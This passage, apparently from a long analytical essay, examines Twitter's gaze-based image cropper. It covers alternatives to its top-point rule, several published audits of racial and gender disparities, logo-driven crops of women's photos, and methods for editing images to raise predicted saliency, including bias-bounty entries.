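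It is also uncertain how much the top-point rule amplifies differences between groups. If 100 photos each show one person from group A and one from group B, and the model gives A 51% of the gaze in every photo, the rule shows A 100 times, while sampling would show A about 51 times. If A instead gets 80% in 52 of the photos and B gets 80% in the other 48, A's average share is still about 51%, but the rule shows A only 52 times. The rule therefore amplifies a small average advantage greatly when it recurs in photo after photo, but very little when there are large differences in both directions. Measuring the amplification in Twitter's model would require the margin between the faces in each photo, as well as which face scored higher.

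### When sampling helps, and its costs

Sampling does what its supporters want when many people upload the same photo separately. If 1,000 people each upload the photo of Ana and Ben, and the cropper samples a focal point for each upload, roughly 510 previews will show Ana and 490 will show Ben.

But suppose a celebrity posts the photo and a million people see that post. The cropper samples once, so they all see the same face. Ben had a 49% chance of being that face, which is fairer to him than no chance. But sampling for each upload does least to divide attention when a single post has a vast audience, which is the situation Yee and colleagues worry about most. The cropper could instead sample for each viewer, but people would then see different previews of the same post and would sometimes be puzzled by each other's replies.

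The main drawback of sampling that Yee and colleagues list is unpredictability, since identical or nearly identical images can get very different crops. Sampling also chooses among locations rather than people, and a real gaze map spreads some of the predicted gaze thinly over the background. If two faces get 30% each and the background gets 40%, then 40% of draws will put the focal point on neither face. Few users would think it fair to centre a share of the previews on the number on a footballer's shirt. Sampling suits photos in which all the leading candidates would make acceptable crops, so using it requires a way to identify those photos.

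It also needs probabilities, and the gaze map would not determine how to compute them from unnormalised scores. If the model returned scores of 5.1 and 5.0 for the two faces, dividing each by their sum would give the first face a 50.5% chance, while a softmax would give it 52.5%.

Another proposal is to average the locations, weighted by their scores. In a tall picture like the Obama–McConnell image, with faces centred 400 and 2,500 pixels from the top and weights of 51% and 49%, the average lies at 1,429, in the white block between the portraits, so the preview would contain nobody. Yee and colleagues anticipate this failure, and add that a small edit such as a line of text at the bottom could shift the crop. Prabhu and colleagues gave Google's cropping service 3,000 tall images with a face at each end and white space between, and it cropped 611 of them to the white space. They suspected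 a symmetry rule like Twitter's, but an averaging step could produce the same crops.

Maximising the total saliency inside the frame doesn't fix this either. If only one face fits, the frame around Ana holds 51% of the saliency, so this rule selects it every time. Any fixed rule that must choose between the two faces will make the same choice each time the same image is uploaded.

That leaves asking the user, and Twitter concluded in 2021 that cropping is "a decision best made by people". A cropper could offer several candidate points, but it would have to space them out, since the five highest scores may all lie on the same cheek. Or users could set one focal point for all preview shapes, though this adds a step for people who don't care how their photo is cropped. Yee and colleagues also suggest cropping automatically but asking for confirmation when the top points are far apart. Padding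 the photo with a plain border avoids the choice, but it makes very tall or wide images tiny.

### Gaze-based cropping in 2026

Apple still offers developers a gaze-based cropper in its Vision framework, a set of image-analysis tools for apps on Apple devices. Apple's current guide recommends the attention-based model, which was trained on eye-tracking data, for thumbnails. The model returns a heat map with values from 0 to 1 and one rectangle that an app can use directly as the crop. To apply Twitter's rule, a developer has to find the focal point in the heat map and place the crop separately. Apple also repeats a confusion from Twitter's announcement by treating the region most likely to draw attention as the "most interesting" one.

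Google's service is harder to classify. A developer sends an image with up to 16 aspect ratios and gets back the corners of a suggested crop, a confidence value and an "importance fraction", according to Google Cloud's guide *Detect crop hints*. In the guide's example, a 2:1 crop has a confidence of 0.80 and an importance fraction of 0.67. Google Cloud elsewhere describes that fraction as the importance of a "salient region". The name suggests a total over the frame rather than a single highest score. The guide mentions neither human gaze nor the training data, so it gives no grounds for calling the service gaze-based.

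Other companies describe their croppers in terms of faces and objects. Microsoft's *Smart-cropped thumbnails (version 4.0 preview)* says its cropper keeps the most important regions and gives priority to any faces it detects. Microsoft has deprecated version 4.0 and will retire it on 25 September 2028. The guide to version 3.2, *Smart-cropped thumbnails*, says the cropper removes distracting elements, finds the area with the main objects and crops to it. Adobe offers a crop that preserves the main subject and another that follows a list of objects in order of priority. A shop could use the second to keep a handbag in view even if people tend to look at the model carrying it.

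Saliency can also be one of several criteria for choosing a crop. Katna, an open-source tool, scores every candidate crop for edges, saliency and faces. The score also depends on how far pixels lie from the edge of the frame and how well the crop follows the rule of thirds, a photographers' guideline for placing a subject off-centre.

The image-hosting service Imgix leaves more of the decision to the customer, according to its *Crop Mode* documentation. It can centre the crop on detected faces, or crop to the busiest area or the area with the most edges. Customers can list several modes in order, and the service uses the first that works. They can also enter the coordinates of a focal point themselves, whereas Twitter's cropper took that point from the gaze map.

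## Audits that compare whose face holds the maximum

Before launching its cropper, Twitter tested whether the focal point fell more often on some groups of people than on others. In each trial, staff put two faces into one image in random order, computed the gaze map and noted whose face held the highest score. The trials covered White–Black, White–Indian, White–Asian and male–female pairs, with 200 trials each. Twitter described the test in October 2020, after users had complained, and said its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias.

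Two hundred trials can easily miss a moderate bias. Even if the model favours neither group, chance can move one group's share of wins about 7 percentage points either way. A model that favoured one group 54% to 46% would pass such a test about four times in five. *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"* objects that Twitter never said which faces it used or what the scores looked like, and that Twitter's later audit doesn't mention the test.

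### Ten thousand pairs of celebrities

Yee and colleagues applied the same method on a much larger scale. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records many people's gender and ethnic group. They dropped photos from before 1950, to avoid greyscale pictures, and kept four groups: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each of the six possible pairings of these groups, they drew a random photo from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the model and recorded which photo contained the focal point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing.

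When a white woman's photo was paired with a Black man's, the woman's photo held the maximum saliency in 63.5% of draws, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1 point. Twitter reported the broader results in May 2021 as differences from an even split. Women were 8 points above 50% when compared with men, and white people were 4 points above it when compared with Black people. The racial gap was 7 points among women and 2 points among men.

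The paper's standard for fairness is demographic parity, which requires two groups to win about equally often. The model has a disparate impact on group *a* relative to group *b* if

P(*a* wins) / P(*b* wins) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the slack one is willing to allow. For Black men against white women, the ratio is 0.365/0.635, or about 0.57, so the model fails the test for any slack up to 0.42.

The 1-point interval covers only the variation from drawing at random from a fixed set of photos. Ten thousand draws from 213 photos of white women use each photo about 47 times, and a different 213 photos might have given a different result. If the photos are treated as a random sample of celebrities, a standard formula for comparing two samples widens the interval to roughly 4 points for white women against Black men and roughly 3 for white men against Black men. The 63.5% is still far from an even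 split, but the 2-point lead of white men is within the wider interval.

The racial labels add another uncertainty. According to a supplement by Prabhu and colleagues, the audit classified only African Americans and Yoruba people as Black. It classified ten ethnic groups as white, including Serbs, Ukrainians, Greeks, Armenians and Swedish-speaking Finns, but had no general category for white Americans. The photos of the two sets of celebrities may therefore differ in place, date and photographer, and these differences could partly explain the win rates. Others cannot easily check this because Twitter published the search method but not the list of photos.

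Yee and colleagues also warn that equal win rates would not make the cropper harmless. Cropping one of two people out of a photo means something different in a post about software engineers than in one about criminals, but both crops count equally toward a win rate.

### Scoring each photo alone

As described earlier, the preference for white men over Black men reversed when Yee and colleagues scored each photo alone. Women's photos still outscored men's across all possible pairs. Among women, the preference for white people shrank.

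Both procedures are reasonable ways to compare how salient two photos are. Scoring a photo alone gives the peak of its gaze map when nothing else is in the image, while joining two photos shows which one has the higher peak when both are in the same image. A cropper also has to compare people within one image when a picture contains several of them, so the joined test is the better guide to who would have been cropped out of previews.

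The reversal could come from the change in a face's surroundings or from comparing maxima across separate images. The published results do not show how much each contributes.

Black padding is an unlikely third cause. The researchers used it to fill the gap when two photos had different heights, and it could have made lighter faces stand out. But the win rates barely changed in the variant where every photo had the same height and needed no padding.

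Placing every portrait beside the same plain grey panel would help separate the remaining causes. Differences in score could then no longer come from differences between the neighbouring images, though they could still come from the portraits' own backgrounds. Releasing the raw values from before any softmax would also help.

The preference for women is the more robust finding because it appears under both procedures. The racial preference depends on the procedure, at least among men. This also complicates the comparison with the winning contest entry, which scored generated faces one at a time and found that lightening the skin tended to raise the maximum saliency. Both results can be right, because the contest entry compared versions of the same face, while the audit compared different people in different photos.

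### Contrast as an explanation

Yee and colleagues recorded the maximum and median saliency scores of each photo scored alone. Women's photos tended to have higher maxima than men's, but their medians did not show the same shift. The model therefore tends to give women's photos higher peaks rather than higher scores throughout, and a cropper that uses only the highest point responds to those peaks.

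The researchers suspected that contrast produces these peaks. Women's heads vary more in brightness and colour than men's, perhaps partly because of make-up. For race, they noticed that most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and that the focal point was sometimes on an eye. Dark eyes contrast more with light skin. In a small additional test, the maximum fell on the Asian person's photo 62% of the time when paired with a Black person's and 60% of the time when paired with a white person's, each with an interval of 4 points. Asian and white people in the photos had similar skin tones, but Asian people had darker eyes, which fits the eye explanation.

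As further support, Yee and colleagues cite an informal test from September 2020 by Vinay Prabhu, who later co-wrote the outside audit. Gizmodo reported at the time that he had tweeted standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database to see how Twitter cropped them. The portraits have white backgrounds, and the crops kept Black people's faces more often, as expected if contrast with the background decides the crop. But the test had only 92 trials, so chance alone could have moved the result by 10 percentage points.

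In later experiments with portraits from the same database, also separated by white space, Twitter's model instead favoured white people. Contrast with the background alone cannot explain this result, although contrast between eyes and skin still might.

The contrast explanation also leaves out the people whose eye movements trained the model. If those viewers looked at white faces more than at Black ones, the network could have learned the preference from them. Yee and colleagues say they did not study this. The published audits also don't compare the winning faces with eye-tracking data for the same joined images, which would show whether the model reproduces a human tendency or adds one of its own. Yee and colleagues argue that contrast would not excuse the disparity even if it explained it, because photographic technology developed around lighter skin.

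### The same faces in three croppers

Prabhu and colleagues used the tall two-face images described earlier, modelled on the Obama–McConnell picture, to compare Twitter's, Google's and Apple's croppers. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers reported their own race and gender. They used only its portraits with neutral expressions, so that lighting, clothing and expression would vary much less than in celebrity photos, and made every face the same size. They made 500 images for each of the six pairings. For Apple, they took the focal point from its gaze map and applied Twitter's cropping rule.

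The table shows how often each cropper kept the first and the second person named. Google's numbers do not add up to 500 because its remaining crops landed on the white block.

| Pairing | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man / Black woman | 231 / 269 | 294 / 120 | 161 / 339 |
| Black man / white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black man / white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
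| Black woman / white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| Black woman / white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |
| White man / white woman | 149 / 351 | 287 / 119 | 317 / 183 |

Over the four pairings of a Black and a white person, Twitter's cropper kept the white person in about 70% of images, compared with 54% in Yee and colleagues' celebrity test. The difference comes from the pairings with white women. The cropper chose white men over Black men 294 times to 206, but white men and Black women were level. According to the paper's text, Black faces lost far more often in both pairings that mix race and gender, but the paper's counts show this only for Black men against white women.

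Apple's model showed the reverse pattern, placing the focal point on the Black person in about 77% of the mixed-race images. Google's service also kept Black people more often overall. Twitter's cropper selected white women most often, while the other two selected them least often. The direction of a racial or gender disparity in one gaze-prediction model is therefore weak evidence of its direction in another.

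The design may be flawed, because Prabhu and colleagues list their pairings in a fixed order and do not mention randomising which face went on top, as Twitter's staff had done before the launch. If the first-named group was always on top, a cropper's bias towards the top or bottom of the image would look like a bias towards a group. The counts are compatible with this. Google's service kept the first-named person more often in all six pairings and Apple's model in five, while Twitter's kept the second-named person more often in five. But a consistent ranking of the four groups could produce the same pattern by coincidence. Rerunning the images with the two faces swapped would settle the question, but turning the images upside down would not, because the faces would be inverted too.

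### Results that change with the size of the image

Prabhu and colleagues warn against relying on their own counts, because they found that changing the height-to-width ratio, lighting or background colour could radically change which groups won. According to *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, the results "dramatically flipped" when they changed the image dimensions or resize ratios, even with the standardised portraits. They therefore fixed every image at the dimensions of the viral picture. They do not publish the flipped results, so it is unclear which pairings reversed and by how much.

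This seems to contradict Yee and colleagues, whose win rates stayed about the same after they scaled all the celebrity photos to one height. The results may differ because Yee and colleagues kept each photo's proportions, so the faces changed in size but not in shape. Prabhu and colleagues varied the proportions of the whole image, which may have stretched the faces or changed the distance between them. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on undistorted photos to give a stretched face the same score as the original.

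Other croppers also gave different results in different settings. When Prabhu and colleagues posted tall images of two politicians on Facebook, a phone browser showed the top face and cut off the bottom one. The desktop site and Facebook's phone app showed the white space in the middle.

If changing the image format can reverse a result, someone who wants to show that a cropper is fair, or unfair, can try formats until one gives the desired answer. Prabhu and colleagues make this point and present their method as a more lasting contribution than their numbers. An audit would be harder to manipulate if the auditors chose the formats before seeing any results and reported the win rates for all of them. The formats should come from photos that people actually post, since a preference that appears only in images five times as tall as they are wide affects few users.

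### Skin hue

Race labels are only a rough guide to what a network receives, which is pixels. Thong, Joniak and Xiang, in *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), measured skin colour from the images instead. They used two dimensions. Tone runs from dark to light on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers counted values above 60 as light. Hue runs from red to yellow. It is an angle,

*h*\* = arctan(*b*\*/*a*\*)

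where *a*\* measures how red a colour is and *b*\* how yellow. They classed angles above 55 degrees as yellow and the rest as red.

Thong and colleagues tested Twitter's model, whose code was still public, on 739 portraits of Asian, Black, Indian, Latino and white volunteers. They divided each ethnic group by gender, which gave ten groups and 45 pairings, and made 500 images per pairing, or 22,500 in total. Each image showed one face above the other with white space between them, as in the grids of Prabhu and colleagues. But Thong and colleagues kept the portraits' proportions, because they too had noticed that resizing affected the cropper.

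They treated each image as a chess game and gave every face an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. All faces start with 1,400 points. If face *i* has rating *R*ᵢ and face *j* has *R*ⱼ, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

The winner then gains 16 × (1 − *p*ᵢ) points and the loser drops by the same amount, so an unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one. Based on the average ratings after all 22,500 games, a light face would be expected to beat a dark one 60.73% of the time, a gap of about 76 points. A face with a red hue would be expected to beat one with a yellow hue 58.25% of the time.

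Light faces with a red hue had the highest ratings, and dark faces with a yellow hue had the lowest. The ratings of light-yellow and dark-red faces did not differ significantly. An audit that measured only tone would have missed this and counted light-skinned people with a yellow hue among those the cropper favours.

Thong and colleagues measured skin colour in this experiment but did not change it. People with lighter or redder skin may also differ in hair, eye colour or the shape of their features, any of which could affect the score. The ratings therefore show that the preference is correlated with skin colour in these portraits, but not that skin colour causes it. They altered the skin colour of faces in a separate experiment, but only to test software that predicts gender and smiles.

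### Crops that cut off the head

Users had also complained that Twitter cropped photos of women to their bodies and left out their heads. Many saw this as the "male gaze", a term from film theory for presenting women as objects for heterosexual men to look at. Some feared that the training data contained the eye movements of men who had looked at women in this way.

Yee and colleagues tested 100 photos of women and 100 of men from their celebrity collection. They chose photos at least 1.25 times as tall as wide, which are more likely to show the whole body, and whose gaze maps had more than one separate bright region. At most 3 photos in each group had a crop that missed the head, and in those the focal point was on something like a jersey number or a badge. The researchers saw the same pattern in ten more photos per gender that showed more skin, such as women in low-cut tops and bare-chested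 men. They concluded that the model may not encode a male gaze, but called the analysis preliminary.

Prabhu and colleagues started from the photos that users had complained about. Many showed women on the red carpet at events such as the Emmys, in front of a wall of sponsors' logos. The researchers traced such pictures to Walt Disney Television's Flickr account and collected 336 full-body photos from seven of its albums, all showing women with logos in the background. They labelled the crops by hand and found that Twitter's cropper had produced what they call "male-gaze-like" crops for 138 photos, or 41%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 46%.

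The focal point matters so much here because the photos are tall. A typical one is 2,000 pixels wide and 3,000 tall, and a preview with the researchers' proportions shows 1,120 rows, a little over a third of the height. If the focal point is on a logo beside the woman's waist, halfway down, the preview runs from row 940 to row 2,060 and leaves out her head. In some photos the focal point was on a logo next to her face, and the crop looked fine by luck. If focal points away from the face caused all the bad crops, as the paper's examples suggest, the model must therefore have put its highest score on something other than a face in more than 41% of cases.

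The two audits are compatible because they selected very different photos. Both attribute the body crops to text, badges, logos and similar details, but Prabhu and colleagues included only photos with such details all over the background. For example, if 5% of the tall photos on Twitter had a logo wall, and the cropper missed the head in 41% of those and 3% of the rest, it would miss the head in 4.9% of tall photos overall. Neither audit measured how common logo walls are, so neither gives the rate for Twitter as a whole.

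The rate also varied widely between albums, from 19% at the 2016 Emmys to 79% at the 2016 ESPYs, a sports awards show. Photos in one album may share a backdrop, so the 336 photos are not independent tests, and the interval of 36% to 46% is too narrow to describe red-carpet photos in general. The experiment also cannot show whether women fare worse than men in front of the same logos, because all the photos are of women. Yee and colleagues did include men and saw similar patterns for both genders.

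Apple's model placed the crop on the face in all 336 photos, and Google's service cut off part of a face in only three. *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"* adds that some academic models trained on similar data also favored logos less than Twitter's did. It suggests that the difference may come from the pruning that made Twitter's network faster, or from the unnamed third-party data that Twitter mentioned in 2018. Running the same photos through the network before and after pruning could test the first possibility. Prabhu and colleagues caution that seven albums and one preview shape are too few to show that Apple's and Google's croppers are better in general.

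The evidence suggests that the crops followed sponsors' logos rather than a learned interest in women's bodies. But the preview is the same for the woman in the photo either way, and people who see it don't know that sponsors' names determined the crop. Yee and colleagues accept that such crops can harm women whatever the mechanism, and cite this as a reason to let users choose the crop.

### Hair, writing and household objects

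Entries in the 2021 contest extended these questions to people with white hair and to images with Arabic script. *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, a project by mattjdavis, also starts from the tendency of text to attract the focal point, and tests images containing more than one language. Cropping a bilingual street sign around one script can remove the other, which some readers need.

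Verő's *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* looked for class bias in photos without relying on faces. It used Dollar Street, a collection of photos of homes and belongings labelled by household income, and treated income as a stand-in for price. The cropper tended to favour cheap rooms over expensive ones, but expensive objects over cheap ones. A preference for wealth or for poverty would not produce both results. Visual differences might explain them, for example if poorer rooms are more cluttered and expensive objects are shinier. Testing that would require changing only the clutter or the shine in a photo.

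## Editing an image to raise its predicted maximum saliency

With access to the model, nobody has to hunt for two photos that differ only in clutter or shine. One can edit a single photo and score both versions, or let a program search for the edit that raises the predicted maximum saliency most. If *M*(*x*) is the highest score in image *x*, the program looks for the settings θ that maximise

*M*(*E*(*x*, θ)) − λ *D*(*x*, *E*(*x*, θ))

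Here *E* is the editing operation, such as a set of colour sliders, and θ gives their positions. *D* measures how far the edited image is from the original, and λ sets the weight of that distance. The program may turn a photo of a cat into a stop sign if λ is zero, and it changes almost nothing if λ is very large.

Suppose the edit adds δ*ⱼ* to the brightness of each pixel *j*, *M* rises at a rate *gⱼ* as that pixel gets brighter, and *D* is the sum of the squared changes. Pixel *j* then contributes *gⱼ*δ*ⱼ* − λδ*ⱼ*² to the objective, which is largest at δ*ⱼ* = *gⱼ*/(2λ). The pixels with the most influence on *M* change the most, and doubling λ halves every change. The rates shift as the image changes, so in practice a program takes many small steps and recalculates the rates after each one.

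### Which way to push

*M* is the score at the focal point *i*\*, so as long as one location is clearly on top, the gradient of *M* is the gradient of that one score:

∂*M*/∂θ = ∂*S*(*x*′, *i*\*)/∂θ, with *x*′ = *E*(*x*, θ)

The scores at all other locations drop out. The edit can still alter pixels far from the focal point if they influence that score.

For example, a photo might show Ana's face with a peak saliency of 5.0 and Ben's with a peak of 4.7. One slider raises Ana's peak by 1 per unit, and another raises Ben's by 2. A program that can move the sliders by one unit in total could raise Ben's peak to 6.7 but Ana's only to 6.0. But a program that follows the gradient uses the whole unit on Ana's slider, because at the start a small move of Ben's slider leaves Ana's peak the highest and so doesn't change *M*.

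Suppose a single slider raises both peaks at those rates. Ben's peak overtakes Ana's when the slider reaches 0.3. *M* is continuous at that point, although it rises twice as fast afterwards. The focal point, however, jumps from one face to the other, and the crop moves with it. At the exact tie *M* has no gradient, so software picks one of the two.

Lowering the maximum is more awkward than raising it, because once a program has pushed Ana's peak below Ben's, it has to lower Ben's, and may then have to lower Ana's again.

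If the model normalises its scores, the gradient has a second part. Write *s*ᵢ for the raw value at location *i* and *p*ᵢ for its share of the predicted gaze. Then

∂ log *M*/∂θ = ∂*s*ᵢ\*/∂θ − Σ *p*ᵢ ∂*s*ᵢ/∂θ

The sum rewards any edit that lowers scores elsewhere, most of all where they are high.

### A smoother maximum

A common way around the problem with Ana and Ben is to replace the maximum with a function called log-sum-exp:

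*M*τ(*x*) = τ log Σ exp(*S*(*x*, *i*)/τ)

Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at all locations, with weights proportional to exp(*S*(*x*, *i*)/τ). If τ is 1 and only the two peaks matter, Ana's peak gets 57% of the weight and Ben's gets 43%. Because Ben's slider is twice as effective, the program now starts with Ben. If τ is 0.1, Ana's peak gets 95% of the weight and the program ignores Ben again.

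Large values of τ cause a different problem, because the smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum by up to τ log *n*, where *n* is the number of locations. With 1,000 grid points and a τ of 1, the difference can reach 6.9, which is more than the height of either peak in the example. A program can then increase the smooth maximum by slightly raising hundreds of background points, without changing the true maximum.

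For a model that returns log probabilities, the smooth function is useless at τ = 1, because it turns them back into probabilities, adds them up to get 1, and returns log 1, which is zero for every image. At any τ, the smooth function only guides the search, and the result to report is the change in *M* itself.

All of this requires gradients, which the compiled program in Twitter's notebook did not readily provide. Without gradients, one can change each setting slightly and rescore the image, which takes 513 runs per step for an edit with 512 settings. Or one can generate random variations, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat.

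### Changing individual pixels

The least restricted kind of edit can change each pixel independently. A greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels. If changing a typical pixel by one level changes *M* by only 0.00001, then changing every pixel by two levels in the direction that raises *M* will raise it by about 5, as long as the effect per level stays the same. Few people would notice the difference between the original and edited images.

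Researchers call such images adversarial examples. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) reports that standard gradient methods tend to produce them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a counterfactual image that explains something. If a program raises a portrait's score by covering it with a faint speckle, we learn that the network is sensitive to the speckle, but little about whether young faces or bright jackets raise the score.

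The problem affects gaze-prediction models as well as classifiers. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (Aberman et al., 2022) gives an example in which noise changes the predicted gaze map while people still see the same salient objects. In such a case, the change in score is no reason to expect people to look somewhere different.

At least one entry in Twitter's contest also attacked the cropping algorithm directly. Twitter gave its $1,000 prize for the most generalizable entry to an "adversarial approach" that avoided cropping by adding padding around the image. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* instead mentions an anonymous contributor who used almost invisible pixels to manipulate the algorithm's preferences. Both accounts may describe the same entry.

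The methods would work for different reasons. Padding can work just by changing the image's shape. A photo 900 pixels wide and 1,600 tall becomes a 16:9 image if its owner adds 972 pixels of border on each side, and the cropper then has nothing to cut. This would work whatever the saliency scores, on any cropper that leaves images of the right shape alone, but the photo would fill less than a third of the preview's width. Nearly invisible pixels don't change the shape, so they have to work by moving the focal point. Only their success would reveal a weakness in the gaze-prediction model.

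### Changing what a photographer would change

A program has fewer ways to exploit the network's quirks if it can only make edits that a person might make in a photo editor. Aberman and colleagues used this approach for the opposite task, making distracting parts of a photo less salient. A user marks the distraction, and the program adjusts an editing operation until a pretrained gaze-prediction model gives that region lower scores. One operation recolours the region. Another stretches nearby, less salient parts of the image over it, and another uses an image generator to replace it with something plausible but duller.

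The program learned only from the gaze-prediction model, without examples of good retouching. Its recolouring operation still learned to match an object's colours to its surroundings, which fits research on human vision showing that clashing colours draw the eye. The gaze-prediction model must have learned some of this from the people whose gaze was recorded in its training data. Aberman and colleagues also ran a perceptual study to see whether viewers' gaze differed between the original and edited photos, a test that the noise example shows is needed.

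GazeShiftNet, which Mejjati and colleagues presented in 2020, restricts the edits further and can draw attention to a region as well as away from it. The user again marks a region, and a neural network predicts settings for adjustments such as exposure, contrast and colour, with one group of settings for the region and another for the rest of the photo. Every pixel in the region gets the same adjustments, so the edits cannot add a hidden pattern to the image. Training rewards edits that shift the predicted gaze and penalises results that look unrealistic. GazeShiftNet predicts the settings for a new photo directly, whereas Aberman's program has to optimise each photo separately. Users can then turn the effect up or down.

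Both methods change the scores in a chosen region rather than targeting *M*, and their effect on the maximum depends on what else is in the photo. If a bright sign has the highest score, dulling it moves the focal point to the next peak. If a face has the highest score, dulling the sign may leave a raw maximum unchanged but raise a normalised one.

### Kulynych's generated faces

Face generators restrict edits in another way, because the program alters the latent code instead of the pixels. Goldwasser and Hooker describe their method as similar to an adversarial attack on an image's representation along a "low-dimensional manifold", here the comparatively small set of pictures that a generator can produce. That set includes younger faces and wider smiles but mostly excludes portraits covered in faint speckle.

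Kulynych published his winning entry on GitHub as "saliency_bias". According to The Verge's *Twitter photo cropping algorithm ai bias bug bounty results*, the faces came from StyleGAN2, an image generator whose latent code has 512 numbers.

Press accounts disagree about what he did with them. AlgorithmWatch describes a tool that optimises faces. According to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he generated people with different physical features, then compared the pictures to see which the model scored higher. According to ZDNet's *could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*, he slightly modified the features of generated faces to find what raised their saliency, until he had a set of faces that all reached "maximum saliency".

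HotHardware quotes Kulynych's own summary, in which he writes that the score rises while "other features of the person's face" stay "relatively unchanged". That only makes sense if he compared altered versions of the same face, rather than just ranking unrelated people. The summary leaves open whether a program followed a gradient or tried variants and kept the best, but both methods optimise the score, so the accounts differ less than they seem to.

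ZDNet's "maximum saliency" is probably a misreading of "predicted maximum saliency". It implies that the faces reached the highest possible score, when each more likely ended with the highest score the search had found for it.

Keeping the highest-scoring variant guarantees some rise. If the scores of 50 random variants follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, even if no trait consistently affects the score. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from changes toward the same traits across many faces, not from the rise alone.

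### What the percentages count

News reports differ on what the entry's best-known figure, 37%, measures. HotHardware reports that lightening the skin raised the score in 37% of cases. ZDNet applies the figure to a broader category, in which the skin became lighter, or else warmer, more saturated and higher in contrast. ZDNet's version fits better with Kulynych's summary, which refers to skin that is "lighter or warmer and smoother". If ZDNet is right, the share of faces whose skin became lighter could be well below 37%.

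Both outlets report that the face was more stereotypically feminine in a quarter of cases and younger in 18%. ZDNet also reports a slimmer face in 18%. The four shares add up to 98%, which is consistent with each face having received a single label, but the summary describes several traits changing together.

HotHardware, ZDNet and The Next Web give neither the number of faces nor the size of the increase. The percentages could have come from only 16 faces, since 6, 4, 3 and 3 out of 16 are 37.5%, 25%, 18.75% and 18.75%, which match the published figures if the decimals are dropped. Many larger samples would also fit. With 16 faces, the 95% interval around the first figure would run from about 18% to 61%, while with 200 it would run from about 31% to 44%.

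A larger gap is that these accounts give no figures for changes in the opposite direction. If 37% of the faces became lighter, that would indicate a clear bias in the model if only 3% became darker, but hardly any if 33% did. Kulynych's summary implies that the changes mostly went one way, but the reported percentages don't show by how much.

StyleGAN2 produces more typical faces with fewer flaws as the latent code approaches its average, so a search that happens to drift towards the average will tend to remove unusual features, however the gaze-prediction model scores them. Labelling three sets of faces would control for this: faces edited to raise the score, faces edited to lower it, and faces changed at random by the same amount. The finding would be much stronger if lowering the score made faces older and heavier about as often as raising it made them younger and slimmer.

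One person assigned the labels, and the write-up accordingly describes the faces as more feminine "as perceived by the coder". It would be better to have several raters look at each pair in random order, without knowing which version had scored higher. This would also show how often people disagree about what changed.

Kulynych acknowledged most of this. He told ZDNet that he had put the entry together in a week and that working so fast could produce a false positive, and he told The Next Web that the entry had "plenty of limitations". He thinks fast, imperfect entries are still worthwhile because they can flag harms that academic researchers would take years to prove. That is a good argument for holding contests if somebody follows up on the results. Twitter held no further public bias bounties, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025).

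### Which trait made the difference

Even if the edits made the same changes to every face, we couldn't tell which of those changes raised the score. StyleGAN2 is trained on photographs, so traits that often appear together in them tend to change together when the latent code is edited. An edit that makes a face look more feminine may also add lipstick, lengthen the hair and soften the lighting. The gaze-prediction model might respond only to the lipstick, because red lips contrast with the skin around them.

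*Towards causal benchmarking of bias* (2020) deals with the same problem in software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. An earlier audit of such software used portraits of members of parliament in Scandinavia and Africa, and found the most errors for women with dark skin. But the women in those portraits differed from the men, and from each other, in more than skin colour. The researchers therefore generated sets of matched faces, which they call transects, in which one attribute changes step by step while the others stay as constant as possible. Human observers rated the attributes of the finished faces, and the analysis used those ratings rather than the changes the generator was supposed to make.

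In the real portraits, gender and skin colour appeared to be the sources of error, but in the matched faces the apparent sources were gender, hair length, age and facial hair. A trait can therefore look like the cause in uncontrolled pictures and lose most of its effect once hair is held constant. This doesn't show that skin colour is irrelevant to Twitter's cropper, which is a different model with a different task.

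Another approach starts from the model and looks for the attributes it responds to. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, developed for image classifiers, trains a new generator together with the classifier it is meant to explain. The generator reconstructs real images, and part of its training penalty is

*L*cls = *D*KL[*C*(*x*′) ‖ *C*(*x*)]

where *C*(*x*) is the classifier's set of label probabilities for the original and *C*(*x*′) is the set for the reconstruction. *D*KL measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are identical. If the classifier is 80% sure that the original shows a cat, the generator pays a penalty for a reconstruction that gets only 60%. An ordinary generator might leave out a detail that hardly affects how the image looks but is important to the classifier.

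A procedure called AttFind then shifts the generator's style coordinates, the internal numbers that control how the output looks, one at a time. It records how much each shift changes the classifier's output and keeps the coordinates with a substantial effect. One of them might control only how far a cat's pupils open. People can look at images with that coordinate turned up and down and describe what they see.

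Adapting StylEx to Twitter's cropper would mean replacing the classifier's output with *M*. A list of coordinates with the average rise in *M* for each would be more informative than counts of what one coder noticed, because it would separate the effect of lipstick from that of jawline and show the size of each. However, one coordinate can still control two traits that people regard as distinct. Goldwasser and Hooker instead let the whole representation change at once, then use separate image descriptors to attribute the change in the model's output to particular features.

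Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, ran a simpler control for the contest using emoji. He found that those with lighter skin tones were more likely to be in the crop, according to The Next Web. Versions of the same emoji share one drawing and differ mostly in skin colour, so age, weight and bone structure cannot explain the result, as they might with a generated face. However, a flat yellow or brown cartoon looks very little like the photographs in which people were being cropped out.

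### From a single portrait to a shared photo

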